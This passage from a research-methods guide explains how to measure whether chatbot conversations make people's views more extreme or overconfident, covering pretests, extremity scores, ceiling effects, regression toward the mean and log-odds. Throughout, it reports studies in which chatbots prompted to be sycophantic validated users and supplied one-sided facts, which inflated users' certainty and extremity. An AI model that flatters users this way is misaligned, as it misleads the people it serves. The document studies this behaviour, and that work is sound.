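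This saving depends on entering the pretest as a predictor in a regression. Many researchers instead subtract the first rating from the second, which multiplies the required sample by 2(1 − *r*) if the two ratings have the same standard deviation. At a correlation of 0.8, subtraction is nearly as good as regression and requires 157 people per group. At 0.5, subtraction doesn't reduce the sample at all, because the error in the first rating adds as much noise as subtracting the rating removes. Regression still reduces the number per group from 393 to 295.

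The calculation also assumes that adding a pretest does not reduce the number of participants and that the effect stays the same size. *Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design* examines the first assumption.

### Whether pretests shrink effects

Political scientists long avoided repeating questions for fear of changing the results. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, tested this concern in six studies, comparing designs that measured opinions more than once with designs that measured them only at the end. The designs tended to give the same results, and repeated measurement was substantially more precise. Clifford and colleagues recommended using repeated measurement as widely as possible, and many researchers followed that advice.

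The main reply, *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025), found a drawback. It noted that the original studies had used only students and volunteers from online panels. Jordan and colleagues ran six classic experiments with 13,163 American adults in three samples, one of them a panel recruited by random sampling. Each participant took part in all six, with a single measurement in two experiments chosen at random and repeated measurements in the other four.

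In one experiment, some participants read that foreign aid makes up about 1% of the federal budget, which made them more supportive of it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the effect in one online sample was 0.111 without a pretest and 0.068 with one. Repeated measurement gave smaller effects in 16 of the 18 comparisons and reduced effects by 20% on average (95% confidence interval 11.5% to 28.5%). The clearest exception was a question about the location of an opioid clinic, where the effect in one sample grew by about three quarters.

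The two papers disagree less than this suggests. Six studies with modest samples could easily miss a 20% reduction, and both research teams recommend repeated measurement in most cases. Jordan and colleagues found that repeated measurement roughly halved the standard error, the typical sampling error of the estimate. They then simulated an experiment with about 400 people and a true effect of 0.20 standard deviations. The posttest-only design detected the effect 52% of the time, and its estimates were off by 0.079 on average. The repeated design detected it 89% of the time, and its estimates were off by 0.052, even though they centred on 0.16 rather than 0.20. With about 1,600 people, the two designs were almost equally accurate. A later version of the paper, *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, reports the same consistent shrinkage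 and still largely supports repeated measurement.

Putting the 20% reduction into the sample-size formula shows when a pretest is worthwhile. The last column assumes that the pretest shrinks a true effect of 0.20 standard deviations to 0.16.

| Correlation between pretest and posttest | People per group if the effect is unchanged | People per group if the pretest shrinks it by 20% |
|---|---|---|
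| No pretest | 393 | – |
| 0.5 | 295 | 460 |
| 0.6 | 252 | 393 |
| 0.8 | 142 | 221 |
| 0.9 | 75 | 117 |

At a correlation of 0.6, the gain in precision and the loss of effect cancel out. Below that, a pretest makes a real effect harder to detect, which is another reason to average several questions instead of relying on one noisy rating. If a pretest reduced the measured effect as much as in the council's example, from 10 points to 4, the correlation would have to exceed 0.92 before the pretest improved the chance of detecting it.

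The 20% figure may not apply to chatbot experiments. The six experiments tested brief information, party cues and changes of wording, and they measured support for policies, not certainty or confidence. A conversation gives people more time to forget their first rating. Chatbot users also usually state their opinion in the first message, so a pretest may add little to the pressure to be consistent. Both arguments suggest a smaller distortion, but this would need to be tested.

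For most chatbot experiments, a pretest and a control group are still the best default. A posttest-only design makes more sense when the sample is very large and the exact size of the effect matters. Jordan and colleagues also suggest considering it for highly sensitive topics, where people may feel more pressure to stick to their first answer. Researchers with a few thousand participants can skip the pretest for a random portion of them to estimate how much it distorts the results.

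### Reducing the influence of the first answer

The usual advice is to separate the two ratings so that people forget the first. Jordan and colleagues tested this by randomly varying the amount of other survey content in between, from none to about twenty items. Each additional item was associated with a slightly smaller effect, by a little over 1% of the average, although the items in between included other repeated questions, which may have influenced people's answers. The researchers still suggest including some unrelated content as a precaution. In a chatbot study, a few filler questions take little time and do no obvious harm, but there is little reason to expect them to help much.

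These surveys mostly took five to ten minutes, so they don't show what happens with a delay of a week. A long gap between pretest and chat should weaken people's memory of their first number. But it also gives beliefs time to change for other reasons, which lowers the correlation, and participants time to drop out. The control group needs to have the same delay.

Filler questions can also hide the study's purpose. If the pretest asks about ten local issues and the chat covers only the closure, the resident won't know beforehand which answer to prepare. She will probably work out the purpose at the posttest, but she won't have entered the conversation already defending her view.

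Asking different but equivalent questions before and after the chat prevents people from copying their first answer. Half the participants get version A before the chat and version B after it, and the other half get the reverse. This works well for known-answer items, such as geography questions, because a researcher can test on other people whether the two sets are equally hard. It works badly for a single belief. "Shops would sell less" and "cafés would lose customers" are different claims, and a resident can give them different probabilities without contradiction. Averaging over both orders cancels a constant difference between the versions, but one person's change is still uninterpretable because it may only reflect the difference between the claims.

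A coarse first question leaves people less to remember. Conlon and Schwardmann asked only which way people were leaning. Someone who has said "I lean against the closure" has no number to copy, although she has taken a side and may feel bound to defend it. The coarse question also reduces precision. Suppose a full rating would correlate 0.8 with the posttest and ratings follow a bell curve. Replacing the full rating with a question that splits people evenly into two sides lowers the correlation to about 0.64, so detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 233 people per group instead of 142. That is still far fewer than the 393 needed without a first measurement. A leaning question is often the best compromise when the main interest is whether people moved further towards their own side. It is a poor choice for measuring confidence inflation, which requires knowing how confident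 each person was at the start.

### Asking people whether they have changed

Asking people afterwards whether AI has made them surer is simpler than running a pretest, but it measures *recalled change*. To report such a change, people have to remember how certain they were, compare that with how certain they are now, and decide that AI made the difference. One such figure, associated with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), is that 44.5% of people feel more certain about their beliefs after interacting with AI.

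People are bad at the first two steps even within a single short survey. In three of their experiments, Jordan and colleagues asked participants whether their view had changed since they answered the same question a few minutes earlier. Among those whose answers had changed, 39% correctly reported the direction, 50% reported no change, and 11% reported the opposite direction. Among those who had given the same answer twice, 19% reported a change. Some of that 19% may have shifted too little to choose a different option, but the errors are still large.

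The researchers found that about 30% of participants changed their answer and about 28% reported a change, but only 41% of those who reported a change had moved in the direction they described. A survey could therefore estimate the overall share of people who changed almost correctly while misidentifying most of the individuals.

Recalling the effect of months of conversations is harder still. Someone who has read that chatbots flatter people may report an effect because she expects one, and someone who became surer for other reasons may credit the chatbot. The 44.5% is therefore better evidence of what people think AI does to them than of how much their certainty rose. There was also no comparison group, so we can't tell whether people would say the same about talking to a friend or reading a newspaper.

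A survey could ask the same people to rate their certainty on several named issues now and again in three months. But people who discuss an issue with a chatbot between the two ratings may differ from those who don't. For example, they may already have been growing more interested in it. Randomly inviting some participants to have such a discussion would solve this problem, provided that the analysis compares everyone invited, including those who ignored the invitation, with everyone not invited.

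## Scoring whether views became more extreme

Suppose the council has residents' ratings of its closure plan from before and after the chat, on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support), with 4 as neutral. The council can score whether the chatbot made residents' views more extreme in at least three reasonable ways, and the answer can depend on which one it picks.

### Three scores

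*Distance from the midpoint* directly measures how extreme a rating is, here by how far it is from 4. The change is the distance after the chat minus the distance before it.

*Outward movement* is how far a person's rating moved in the direction they first favoured. For a supporter it is the second rating minus the first, and for an opponent it is the first minus the second. A negative score means the person moved inward, towards the other side.

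The *gap between sides* is the average rating of the people who started as supporters minus the average rating of those who started as opponents. It describes a group, so it can't be calculated for a single resident.

| Resident | Before | After | Change in distance | Outward movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter becomes a stronger supporter | 6 | 7 | +1 | +1 |
| Supporter softens | 6 | 5 | −1 | −1 |
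| Supporter becomes an opponent | 6 | 2 | 0 | −4 |
| Mild supporter becomes a strong opponent | 5 | 1 | +2 | −4 |
| Neutral resident becomes a supporter | 4 | 6 | +2 | No direction |

The two individual scores agree for anyone who stays on the same side of the midpoint. When someone crosses it, the change in distance exceeds outward movement by twice the person's final distance from the midpoint. The resident who goes from 6 to 2 has changed her mind about the closure, yet her distance is 2 both times. If a chatbot completely changes many people's minds, most of its effect won't appear in the distance score.

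Distance is still the right score for measuring whether opinions in the town are stronger than before. But the usual worry about sycophantic chatbots is that they push people further in the direction they already leaned, and outward movement measures that directly.

The gap between supporters and opponents grows by the sum of the two sides' average outward movements. If both sides move outward by half a point, the gap grows by a whole point, so the change in the gap looks about twice as large as the change in individuals. The gap also gives both sides equal weight, however many people are on each. Suppose 90 supporters each move outward by 0.2 points and 10 opponents each move inward by 1 point. Average outward movement is then +0.08, while the gap has narrowed by 0.8. Researchers can prevent confusion by reporting each side's movement separately.

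One advantage of the gap is that it doesn't change with ordinary persuasion in one direction. If the chatbot makes every resident one point more favourable to the closure, supporters become more extreme and opponents more moderate, but the gap stays the same. The gap also doesn't measure differences within a side. If two supporters start at 5 and 7 and both end at 6, they disagree less, but their average is unchanged.

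### People who start at the midpoint

A resident who first answers 4 has no side, so she has no outward movement score, and the council leaves her out of both groups when it calculates the gap. She does have a distance score, but it starts at zero, so it can only stay there or rise.

That makes the distance score sensitive to random error. Suppose many residents' true views stay at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. They all answer 50 the first time, but their second answers contain random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. Their average rating would stay at 50, but their average distance from 50 would rise to about 8 points, because errors in both directions count as extremity. (For errors that follow a bell curve, the average error size is about 0.8 standard deviations.) If their true views were 70 instead, errors above and below 70 would mostly cancel, adding only about 0.2 points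 to the average distance from 50.

A control group removes this inflation only if its answers are as noisy as the chat group's. If discussing the closure raised the standard deviation of the error from 10 to 13 points, neutral residents in the chat group would gain about 2.4 more points of distance than those in the control group. The distance scores could look the same if the chatbot had really pushed some neutral residents towards support and others towards opposition.

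It's best to report people who start at the midpoint separately, giving the share who ended on each side and the share who didn't move. Researchers should never assign them a side based on their final rating, because everyone who moved would then count as having become more extreme. Asking people which way they lean, with only two possible answers, avoids the problem by giving everyone a side, though some will choose more or less at random.

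### Political views after agreeable and disagreeable chats

Rathje and colleagues tested political attitudes in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Their first experiment had 1,083 American participants, as Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes. Participants rated their agreement with gun control and their certainty about it, had a short chat with GPT-4o, and gave both ratings again. There were four conditions:

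- an unprompted chatbot, with no special instructions
- a sycophantic chatbot, with instructions to validate and affirm the participant's perspective
- a disagreeable chatbot, with instructions to question the participant's beliefs and open them up to other views
- a control conversation about owning dogs and cats.

The second experiment repeated this design with 1,019 people, using GPT-5 and the topics of abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third had 1,183 participants and used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. According to Hedrih, the research was still a preprint in January 2026 and had not been peer reviewed.

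Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, quotes some of the preprint's figures. The sycophantic chatbot raised attitude extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04. The unprompted chatbot did not significantly raise extremity, although the researchers had predicted that it would. Both increases are small averages. A rise of 2.68 points could mean that nearly everyone moved slightly, or that one person in ten moved by about 27 points and the rest did not move.

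The evidence on disagreeable chatbots is less clear, though it is stronger for extremity than for certainty. The abstract reports that they lowered both but doesn't name the comparison. Conlon and Schwardmann summarize the same experiments more cautiously, writing that explicitly sycophantic or anti-sycophantic models "sometimes" shifted attitudes. Iyer quotes a 2.28-point fall in extremity compared with the control condition, in which people talked about pets. He gives no such figure for certainty. If the abstract is comparing the disagreeable chatbot with the sycophantic one, certainty would have been about 4 points lower even if the disagreeable chatbot had no effect.

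If the researchers scored extremity as distance from the midpoint, the 2.28 points may understate how far the disagreeable chatbot moved people, because someone who switched fully to the other side would show little change. The average could also hide people who moved in the opposite direction. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), in which 336 people talked to chatbots instructed to argue from a political stance, suggests that moderates were easier to convince and that people with more extreme views sometimes dug in when the chatbot disagreed. This comes from an exploratory reading of the conversations, so it is weak evidence about who moves, but it is a reason to report results by starting position.

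An opposing chatbot may also have delayed effects. Song et al. (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, found that people who had talked with one were significantly more likely to shift their stance in a later discussion with other people. A shift can make a view more or less extreme, so a count of shifts can't replace a score for movement toward the extremes.

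### Facts or validation

A sycophantic chatbot usually both tells users they are right and gives them facts that support their side. Rathje and colleagues separated these behaviors in their third experiment. Some participants talked to a sycophantic or disagreeable chatbot that provided facts, and others talked to one that only validated or challenged them.

When the chatbots provided facts, people who talked to the sycophantic one ended up with more extreme views than people who talked to the disagreeable one. Without facts, there was no such difference. The researchers concluded from this that one-sided facts, more than validation, make views more extreme.

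The comparison is between two chatbots, so it doesn't show which of them moved people. A significant difference in one pair but not the other also doesn't prove that facts made the difference larger. To establish that, researchers have to test the two differences against each other.

### Choices after ordinary and sycophantic chats

Conlon and Schwardmann measured the gap between sides using choices, whereas Rathje and colleagues had used attitudes. They recruited 1,510 American adults, who each completed ten of thirty tasks. In one task, participants decided how much of $3 to send to a stranger. After reading the instructions, they said whether they were leaning towards "Send little or nothing" or "Send a substantial amount". There was no middle option, so every participant had to choose a side.

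People earned nothing for reporting their leaning honestly, but the leanings they reported predicted their choices. Among participants who had no chat, those leaning towards the higher option chose higher amounts on average in all 30 tasks, and the difference was statistically significant in 29.

The researchers assigned the three conditions (no chat, ordinary chatbot, more sycophantic chatbot) task by task, so every participant completed at least three tasks in each condition. The more sycophantic chatbot had one extra instruction, to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. The chats lasted two and a half to four minutes and opened with a prewritten message stating the participant's leaning. Participants could edit this message, but only about 14% did.

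The analysis used the following regression:

choice = *a* + *b*₀ × Up + *b*₁ × (Chat × Up) + *b*₂ × (Chat × Down) + error

Up equals 1 for people leaning towards the higher option and 0 for everyone else, Down is the reverse, and Chat equals 1 for people who talked to the chatbot. *a* is the average choice of down-leaners who had no chat, and *b*₀ is the gap between the average choices of up-leaners and down-leaners who had no chat. The chat's effect is *b*₁ on up-leaners and *b*₂ on down-leaners, so it changes the gap by *b*₁ − *b*₂. The researchers measured choices in standard deviations, calculated from people who did the same task without a chat.

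| Effect compared with no chat, in standard deviations | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Up-leaners (*b*₁) | −0.113 | −0.012 |
| Down-leaners (*b*₂) | +0.103 | +0.021 |
| Gap between sides (*b*₁ − *b*₂) | −0.216 | −0.033 |
| Standard error of the change in the gap | 0.035 | 0.036 |

Without a chat, the gap was 1.03 standard deviations, so the ordinary chatbot closed about a fifth of it. Both sides moved toward each other by similar amounts. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap did not change significantly (95% confidence interval about −0.10 to +0.04), so a substantial average widening in these tasks is unlikely. The two chatbots' effects differed (p < 0.001), so the added sycophancy cancelled most of the narrowing.

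Because participants gave no numerical answer before the chat, "inward" here means compared with similar people who had no chat. The data don't show which participants changed their planned choice or by how much.

With the ordinary chatbot, the estimated gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, ten of them significantly at the 10% level. It widened significantly in only one, which asked how much people would pay for coffee. Chance alone would produce one or two such results in thirty tests. Three tasks offered only two choices, and when the researchers replaced those choices with participants' ratings of how likely each option was to be best, the overall narrowing fell to 0.134 standard deviations. They also checked answers near the ends of the scales and concluded that these did not explain the result.

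Each participant talked to both chatbots, so the ordinary one might have seemed critical by comparison with the sycophantic one. If so, the narrowing should have grown as participants talked to more chatbots. It was 0.18 standard deviations in the first five tasks and 0.24 in the last five, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.36).

Conlon and Schwardmann also asked participants how confident they were in their initial leaning. After deciding how much to send the stranger, for instance, participants rated how certain they were that the right amount was above $1.50 rather than below it. The gap between the sides on these ratings narrowed by 0.05 standard deviations, which was not significant (p = 0.18). Choices can converge without much change in these ratings, because someone who had planned to send $2.50 but sends $2.00 can be just as sure that the right amount is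 above $1.50. These ratings also differ from participants' certainty about their exact choice, which rose.

The content of the replies mattered more than their tone. In the average ordinary chat, 62% of the considerations the chatbot raised favoured the user's leaning, compared with 77% in the more sycophantic chats. Across tasks and chatbots, each 10-percentage-point increase in this share was associated with about 0.11 standard deviations less narrowing of the gap. The share predicted the change in the gap better than ratings of the chatbot's agreement did, and flattery was the weakest predictor of the three. The third experiment by Rathje and colleagues supports the same conclusion.

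### Why the results differ

The two papers seem to contradict each other, but much of the contradiction comes from comparing different chatbots.

| Chatbot | Extremity of political attitudes (Rathje and colleagues) | Gap between opposite choices (Conlon and Schwardmann) |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreeable | Fell by 2.28 points compared with control | Not tested |
| Ordinary | No significant rise | Narrowed by 0.216 standard deviations |
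| Prompted to be sycophantic | Rose by 2.68 points | No significant change |

Neither paper found that an ordinary chatbot made people's views more extreme on average. Both found that a chatbot prompted to be sycophantic left people with more extreme views than a less agreeable one did. In the economic tasks, the ordinary chatbot made people's views more moderate than they had been, while the sycophantic one left them about the same. On political topics, the ordinary chatbot had no clear effect, and the sycophantic one made views more extreme.

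The strength of the prompts could explain some of this. Almost a quarter of the considerations in the more sycophantic economic chats still went against the user's leaning. If the relationship between content and narrowing continued in a straight line, the gap would start to widen once roughly 80% of considerations favoured the user. A chatbot that supplied nearly all its facts on one side of the gun debate could easily be past that point. This is a rough extrapolation from correlations across tasks, but researchers could check it by measuring the share of supporting considerations in the political chats. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening messages to 54 other models, all of which were less one-sided than their more sycophantic version, so their ordinary chatbot is the better guide to what people normally use. But even an unmodified model raised people's confidence in the number puzzle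 that Batista and Griffiths used.

The prompts can't explain why the ordinary chatbots had different effects. The topic seems the most plausible cause. Most Americans have heard the main arguments about gun control many times, and some regard their position as part of who they are. Another of the economic tasks asked how many hours to spend training each of two imaginary horses. Few people have a settled view on that, so a chatbot can teach them more about it, even when it flatters them. Conlon and Schwardmann warn that sycophancy may have stronger effects on subjects tied to identity or ego, and the personal conflicts that Cheng and colleagues studied fit that description. The narrowing was about the same in moral and non-moral tasks, but sharing $3 with a stranger is a weak test of how people respond when a chatbot discusses abortion.

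The difference between attitudes and choices could also matter, though it is hard to separate from the difference in topic. Most of the economic choices affected what participants earned, which gave them a reason to listen to a good objection, whereas they lost nothing by exaggerating an attitude rating. One of the thirty tasks did measure an attitude, support for a hypothetical policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 and cause 10% inflation, and its gap did not widen significantly. But with about 340 answers for that comparison, the margin of error on a single task is roughly 0.4 standard deviations, so the result is weak evidence about attitudes in general. The ratings of confidence in the initial leaning are more informative. They narrowed much less than the choices did, which suggests that part of the depolarization is specific to choices. But they didn't widen, so moving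 from choices to beliefs isn't enough to reproduce the political result.

The scores themselves may add to the difference. If the ordinary chatbot persuaded some participants to cross the midpoint on gun control, a distance score would miss much of that movement, while a gap between starting sides would include it. Anyone with the original ratings could test this by calculating all three scores.

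The choice of control group is the least convincing explanation for the narrowing. Rathje and colleagues used a chat about pets, and Conlon and Schwardmann used no chat at all. For this difference to matter enough, a few minutes of unrelated conversation would have to bring people's choices closer together by about 0.2 standard deviations, and there is no obvious reason why it would. Extra time to think doesn't seem to be responsible, because the narrowing was no larger in tasks where people took longer to decide. The difference between the ordinary and sycophantic chatbots in the economic tasks doesn't depend on the control group, because both chatbots were compared with the same one.

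Researchers could separate the effect of topic from the effect of answer type by asking the same people both political and economic questions, using the same randomly assigned chatbots throughout. On each question, participants would state an attitude and make a choice with real consequences. On gun control, for example, they could rate their support and then divide a small donation between two opposing campaign groups.

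## Scale limits and regression toward the mean

Suppose the council asks residents how certain they are of their view of the closure, on a scale from 1 (not at all certain) to 7 (very certain). Suppose also that a chat would make every resident 1 point more certain, except that residents who already answer 7 can't give a higher rating. The average rating would rise by only 0.6 points if 40% of residents start at 7, and by 0.9 points if 10% do. This loss of measurable change near the top of a scale is called a *ceiling effect*. It can make one group look easier to influence than another even when the chat affected both equally.

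### What a ceiling hides

If the 40% figure came from people who discussed gun control and the 10% figure from people who discussed how to train two imaginary horses, a researcher might conclude that settled political views partly protect people from a flattering chatbot, even though only the starting answers differed.

The same mistake can happen within a group. Residents who started between 1 and 6 gained a full point, and those who started at 7 gained nothing. Because the scale ended at 7, it could not record a rise in confidence among the most certain residents, so their change of zero is not evidence that the chatbot affected only people who had some doubt.

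The scale's upper limit hides more of a stronger effect. Suppose 40% of people start at 7, the top of the scale, 30% at 6 and 30% at 5 or below, and the chat adds 2 points instead of 1. The measured average rise is then 0.9 points, less than half the real one.

Falls in certainty are easier to record. If a disagreeable chatbot made everyone 1 point less certain, residents at 7 could answer 6, and the average would drop by the full point as long as nobody started at 1. Compared with the 0.6-point rise, that drop would make disagreement look more powerful than flattery. But the scale can also miss falls. *The As-If Machine* (2026) notes that a person who picks the top answer may hold exactly that position or a stronger one that the scale can't express. Someone with a stronger position could become less certain and still answer 7.

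In real data, the share of the change lost to a scale limit is often larger than the share of people at the limit, because people just below it can register only part of their change. Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*, simulated pretests and posttests with a ceiling and a medium-sized rise. When 10%, 20% and 30% of people were at the ceiling at pretest, ignoring it understated the rise by about 15%, 28% and 39%.

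The damage was much worse when true scores spread out between the two tests. With a posttest standard deviation 1.5 times the pretest one, the three figures became about 44%, 61% and 72%. A ceiling could also make the average appear to change when it hadn't, because some people's scores had risen, others' had fallen, and the ceiling cut off many of the rises. With 100 participants and 10% at the limit, the usual test found a significant difference in 18% of these simulations instead of the expected 5%. Scores spread out this much after conversations in one of the *Just the Facts* experiments on conspiracy beliefs.

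### Regression toward the mean

People who give an unusually high rating tend to give a less unusual one the next time, even if nothing has happened in between. Some of them really are very certain, but others misread the question, rounded up or answered in a bold mood, and those errors are unlikely to repeat. Statisticians call this *regression toward the mean*. If people's real certainty hasn't changed and the errors in the two ratings are independent, the expected second rating is

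average + reliability × (first rating − average)

Someone who scores 2 standard deviations above average on the first test should score about 1.6 above it on retest if the measure's reliability is 0.8, and about 1.2 if it is 0.6.

Suppose confidence ratings average 60 with a standard deviation of 15 and a reliability of 0.8, and the council invites only residents who answered 90. Their average should fall to 84 on a second rating, even without a chat. The next table shows the results the council would see with and without a control group.

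| True effect of the chat | Chat group, before and after | Apparent effect without a control group | Control group, before and after | Effect with a control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 → 84 | Confidence fell by 6 | 90 → 84 | 0 |
| Raises confidence by 6 | 90 → 90 | No change | 90 → 84 | 6 |
| Raises confidence by 10 | 90 → 94 | Confidence rose by 4 | 90 → 84 | 10 |

Without a control group, a chat that has no effect on people who start high will seem to moderate them, and one that inflates their confidence by 6 points will look harmless. Residents who first answered 30 should average 36 on retest even if the chat has no effect, which looks like inflation. If a researcher recruits strong supporters and strong opponents of the closure, both groups should move toward the middle on retest, so the chatbot will seem to have narrowed the gap.

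Ostermann, Willich and Lüdtke (2008), in *Regression toward the mean*, warn that researchers are likely to mistake regression for a real treatment effect in uncontrolled studies. The control groups' confidence barely changed in the two chatbot experiments that recruited conspiracy believers, so regression can't have been large in either. Participants may have remembered their first rating and repeated its error. A gap of several weeks between ratings would probably produce more regression.

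If the control group becomes less certain about the closure, that is weak evidence that the pretest made people reconsider, because regression toward the mean could also produce the fall. Control groups in trials of brief counselling for drinkers often report drinking less, and some researchers suspected that answering the questions had made people cut down. McCambridge, Kypri and McElduff (2014), in *Regression to the mean and alcohol consumption*, examined 967 people in New Zealand who answered a drinking questionnaire twice, six months apart. Those with higher first scores showed larger falls, as regression would predict.

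Random assignment after recruitment keeps regression toward the mean from biasing the estimate of the overall effect. To estimate effects by starting point, researchers should compare people who began at 90 and had the chat with people who began at 90 and had the control conversation.

If a control group is impossible, the council can ask for two ratings before the chat, use the first to choose participants, and measure change from the second. Most of the regression will then happen before the chat begins. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* similarly recommends looking at a period without any intervention to see how far extreme scores move on their own. Ostermann and colleagues offer a fallback for finished studies when the population's average is unknown. The researcher tries a range of reasonable averages and reports which would leave a treatment effect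 after allowing for regression.

### Leaving room to move

The best time to deal with a ceiling is before collecting data. *Analysis of change in patient-reported outcome measures with floor and ceiling effects*, a simulation study of health questionnaires, concludes that "design trumps analysis in most scenarios". The council could test ten questions on a small sample and keep those where few people choose answers at either end of the scale.

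Choosing topics on which people hold mild opinions limits the results to people who had room to move. An experiment on mild opinions about town planning can't show what a chatbot does to someone who is already sure that vaccines are poison. Excluding everyone who starts at 7, the top of the scale, has the same limitation. Excluding people who *finish* at 7 is much worse, because the chat affects who finishes there, so the remaining groups are no longer comparable.

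A wider scale can help when people at the top differ from one another. Three people who all answer 7 out of 7 might answer 88, 95 and 100 on a scale from 0 to 100. Stronger labels at the ends can also help, since fewer people will claim to be "as certain as I am of my own name" than "very certain". But some people will choose the highest number on any scale. For confidence in a factual claim, the researcher could instead ask for the chance of being wrong, with options such as 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. This separates people near the top, though many have little sense of the difference between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000.

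Whatever the scale, researchers should report the share of people at each limit, before and after, in every group. If 38% of the chat group started at 7, the top of the scale, readers should distrust a small average rise, because those people could not score higher. A change in the share can also reveal an effect. The second study in *The As-If Machine* tested whether personalized AI-generated counterfactuals change attitudes to policy risks. The counterfactuals raised the share of people at the top of the scale by 7.0 to 11.2 percentage points on all seven attitude questions, though we can't tell from the share how much higher those people would have scored without the limit.

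### Models for ratings at the limit

A *Tobit model* tries to estimate that missing movement. It treats a rating of 7 as "7 or more", assumes that true scores follow a bell curve, and uses the ratings below the limit to estimate the part of the curve that the scale cut off. In Wang and Li's simulations, a version that treats both the pretest and the posttest this way recovered the true change with little bias.

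They also applied it to 96 young adults who tried to recall twelve words on two occasions. A third recalled all twelve the first time, and 42% did the second time. The raw average rose by 0.18 words, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.094), while the Tobit estimate of the increase was 0.38 words (p = 0.045). The 0.20-word difference between the estimates depends on an assumption about how many words these people would have recalled from a longer list, but they were not given one.

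The simulations drew true scores from bell curves, so they show how well the method works when its main assumption holds. Real attitudes may not fit a single bell curve, and they won't if half the town strongly supports the closure and half strongly opposes it.

It also matters whether researchers apply the model to the ratings or to change scores. Someone who answers 7 twice and someone who answers 4 twice both have a change score of 0, which doesn't show which of them hit the scale's limit. The simulation study of health questionnaires found that a simple Tobit model did not correct an analysis of change scores. A multilevel version, which accounts for repeated ratings from the same person, could recover the effect under specific assumptions.

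Probabilities can't exceed 100%, so a resident who is 100% confident that shop sales would fall can't be any more confident. She may have rounded up from 99.6%, but rounding is a different problem from a certainty scale that stops too early.

*Ordered logistic regression* assumes an underlying scale with cut-points between the answers, and estimates how far the chat shifts people along it. The step from 6 to 7 therefore doesn't have to equal the step from 3 to 4. This suits seven-point questions well if people use the answers the same way before and after the chat, but it still can't detect movement within the top category.

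No later calculation can recover differences between people that their answers didn't capture. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) demonstrates this with simulated exams that became too easy for the examinees. When almost nobody had a perfect score, the top fifth of examinees had about 369 different estimated abilities. When a quarter had perfect scores, there were only about 43, and two quite different scoring methods gave the same count.

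### Log-odds

Percentage points can understate changes near certainty for another reason. Moving from 95% to 99% takes much stronger evidence than moving from 50% to 54%, although both are 4 points. The *log-odds* of a probability *p* put the two on a common scale of evidence:

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

On the log-odds scale, evidence of a given strength moves every probability by the same amount. That amount is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule, which is the probability of a reply if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

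| Change in confidence | Percentage points | Change in log-odds | Ratio needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 54% | 4 | 0.16 | 1.2 |
| 60% to 85% | 25 | 1.33 | 3.8 |
| 95% to 99% | 4 | 1.65 | 5.2 |

In log-odds, a rise from 95% to 99% needs stronger evidence than a rise from 60% to 85%. An average in percentage points would count the first rise as less than a sixth the size of the second. Log-odds therefore help detect unjustified rises among people who were already confident.

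Log-odds fail at the ends of the scale, because the log-odds of 100% are infinite. Researchers usually replace 100% with a slightly lower number, and the choice affects the result. If a participant moves from 95% to 100%, her log-odds rise by 1.65 if 100% is replaced with 99%, by 2.35 with 99.5%, and by 3.96 with 99.9%. A few such participants can dominate a group's average change.

Log-odds also magnify rounding near the ends of the scale. Someone whose real confidence rises from 98.4% to 98.6% may report 98 and then 99. The real change in log-odds is 0.14, but the reported change is 0.70, about the same as moving from 50% to 67%. Reporting 51 instead of 50 adds only 0.04.

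A sensible compromise is to report the main result in percentage points, then repeat the analysis in log-odds with at least two different sets of replacement values for 0 and 100. If the conclusion depends on which values are used, the data are too coarse near the ends of the scale to support it. This approach doesn't apply to certainty or attitude scales, because a rating of 6 out of 7 isn't a probability.

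### A check for boundary effects

Conlon and Schwardmann's main result was that an ordinary chatbot brought opposite-leaning choices closer together. They had to consider scale limits because a limit could produce the same pattern. If people already choose near the end of the scale that matches their leaning, anything that makes their answers more random will mostly move them toward the middle, so the chatbot could narrow the gap by confusing people.

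To check, they measured how far the average choice in each task, among people who had no chat, was from the end of the scale on the person's own side. In the vast majority of tasks, it was far from the end. They then tested whether the gap narrowed more in tasks where people started closer to the end. Across the 27 tasks with more than two options, the relationship was not statistically significant (p = 0.15).

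That test included too few tasks (27) to rule out a boundary effect. The estimated slope was in the direction such an effect would produce, at 0.006 standard deviations more narrowing for each percentage point closer people were to the end of the scale, or about 0.06 for 10 points. The other argument is stronger, because the ordinary chatbot made answers more accurate on tasks with a correct answer, which random confusion wouldn't do.

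The three tasks with only two options had a more obvious problem, because a two-option choice can record movement away from a participant's leaning but not further towards it. In one of these tasks, participants either paid $0.30 to vote for a policy or kept the money. Someone who would have voted before the chat is already at the limit of this measure. Her choice stays the same if the chat raises her certainty from 60% to 95%, but she may switch if it lowers her certainty from 55% to 45%.

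Certainty ratings leave room to move in both directions. Using them instead for these tasks, a tenth of the total, reduced the overall narrowing by about a third, from 0.207 to 0.134 standard deviations, in the analysis that adjusts for differences between people and between tasks. The remaining narrowing is still clearly different from zero, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.06 to 0.21.

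The scale limit may not explain the whole drop, because the same chat can affect confidence and choices differently. Across all the tasks, the more sycophantic chatbot left the gap in choices about the same but widened the gap in confidence about people's initial leanings by 0.12 standard deviations. Still, 0.13 is the safer figure for the narrowing because it depends less on answers that could move in only one direction.

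### Change scores and pretest adjustment

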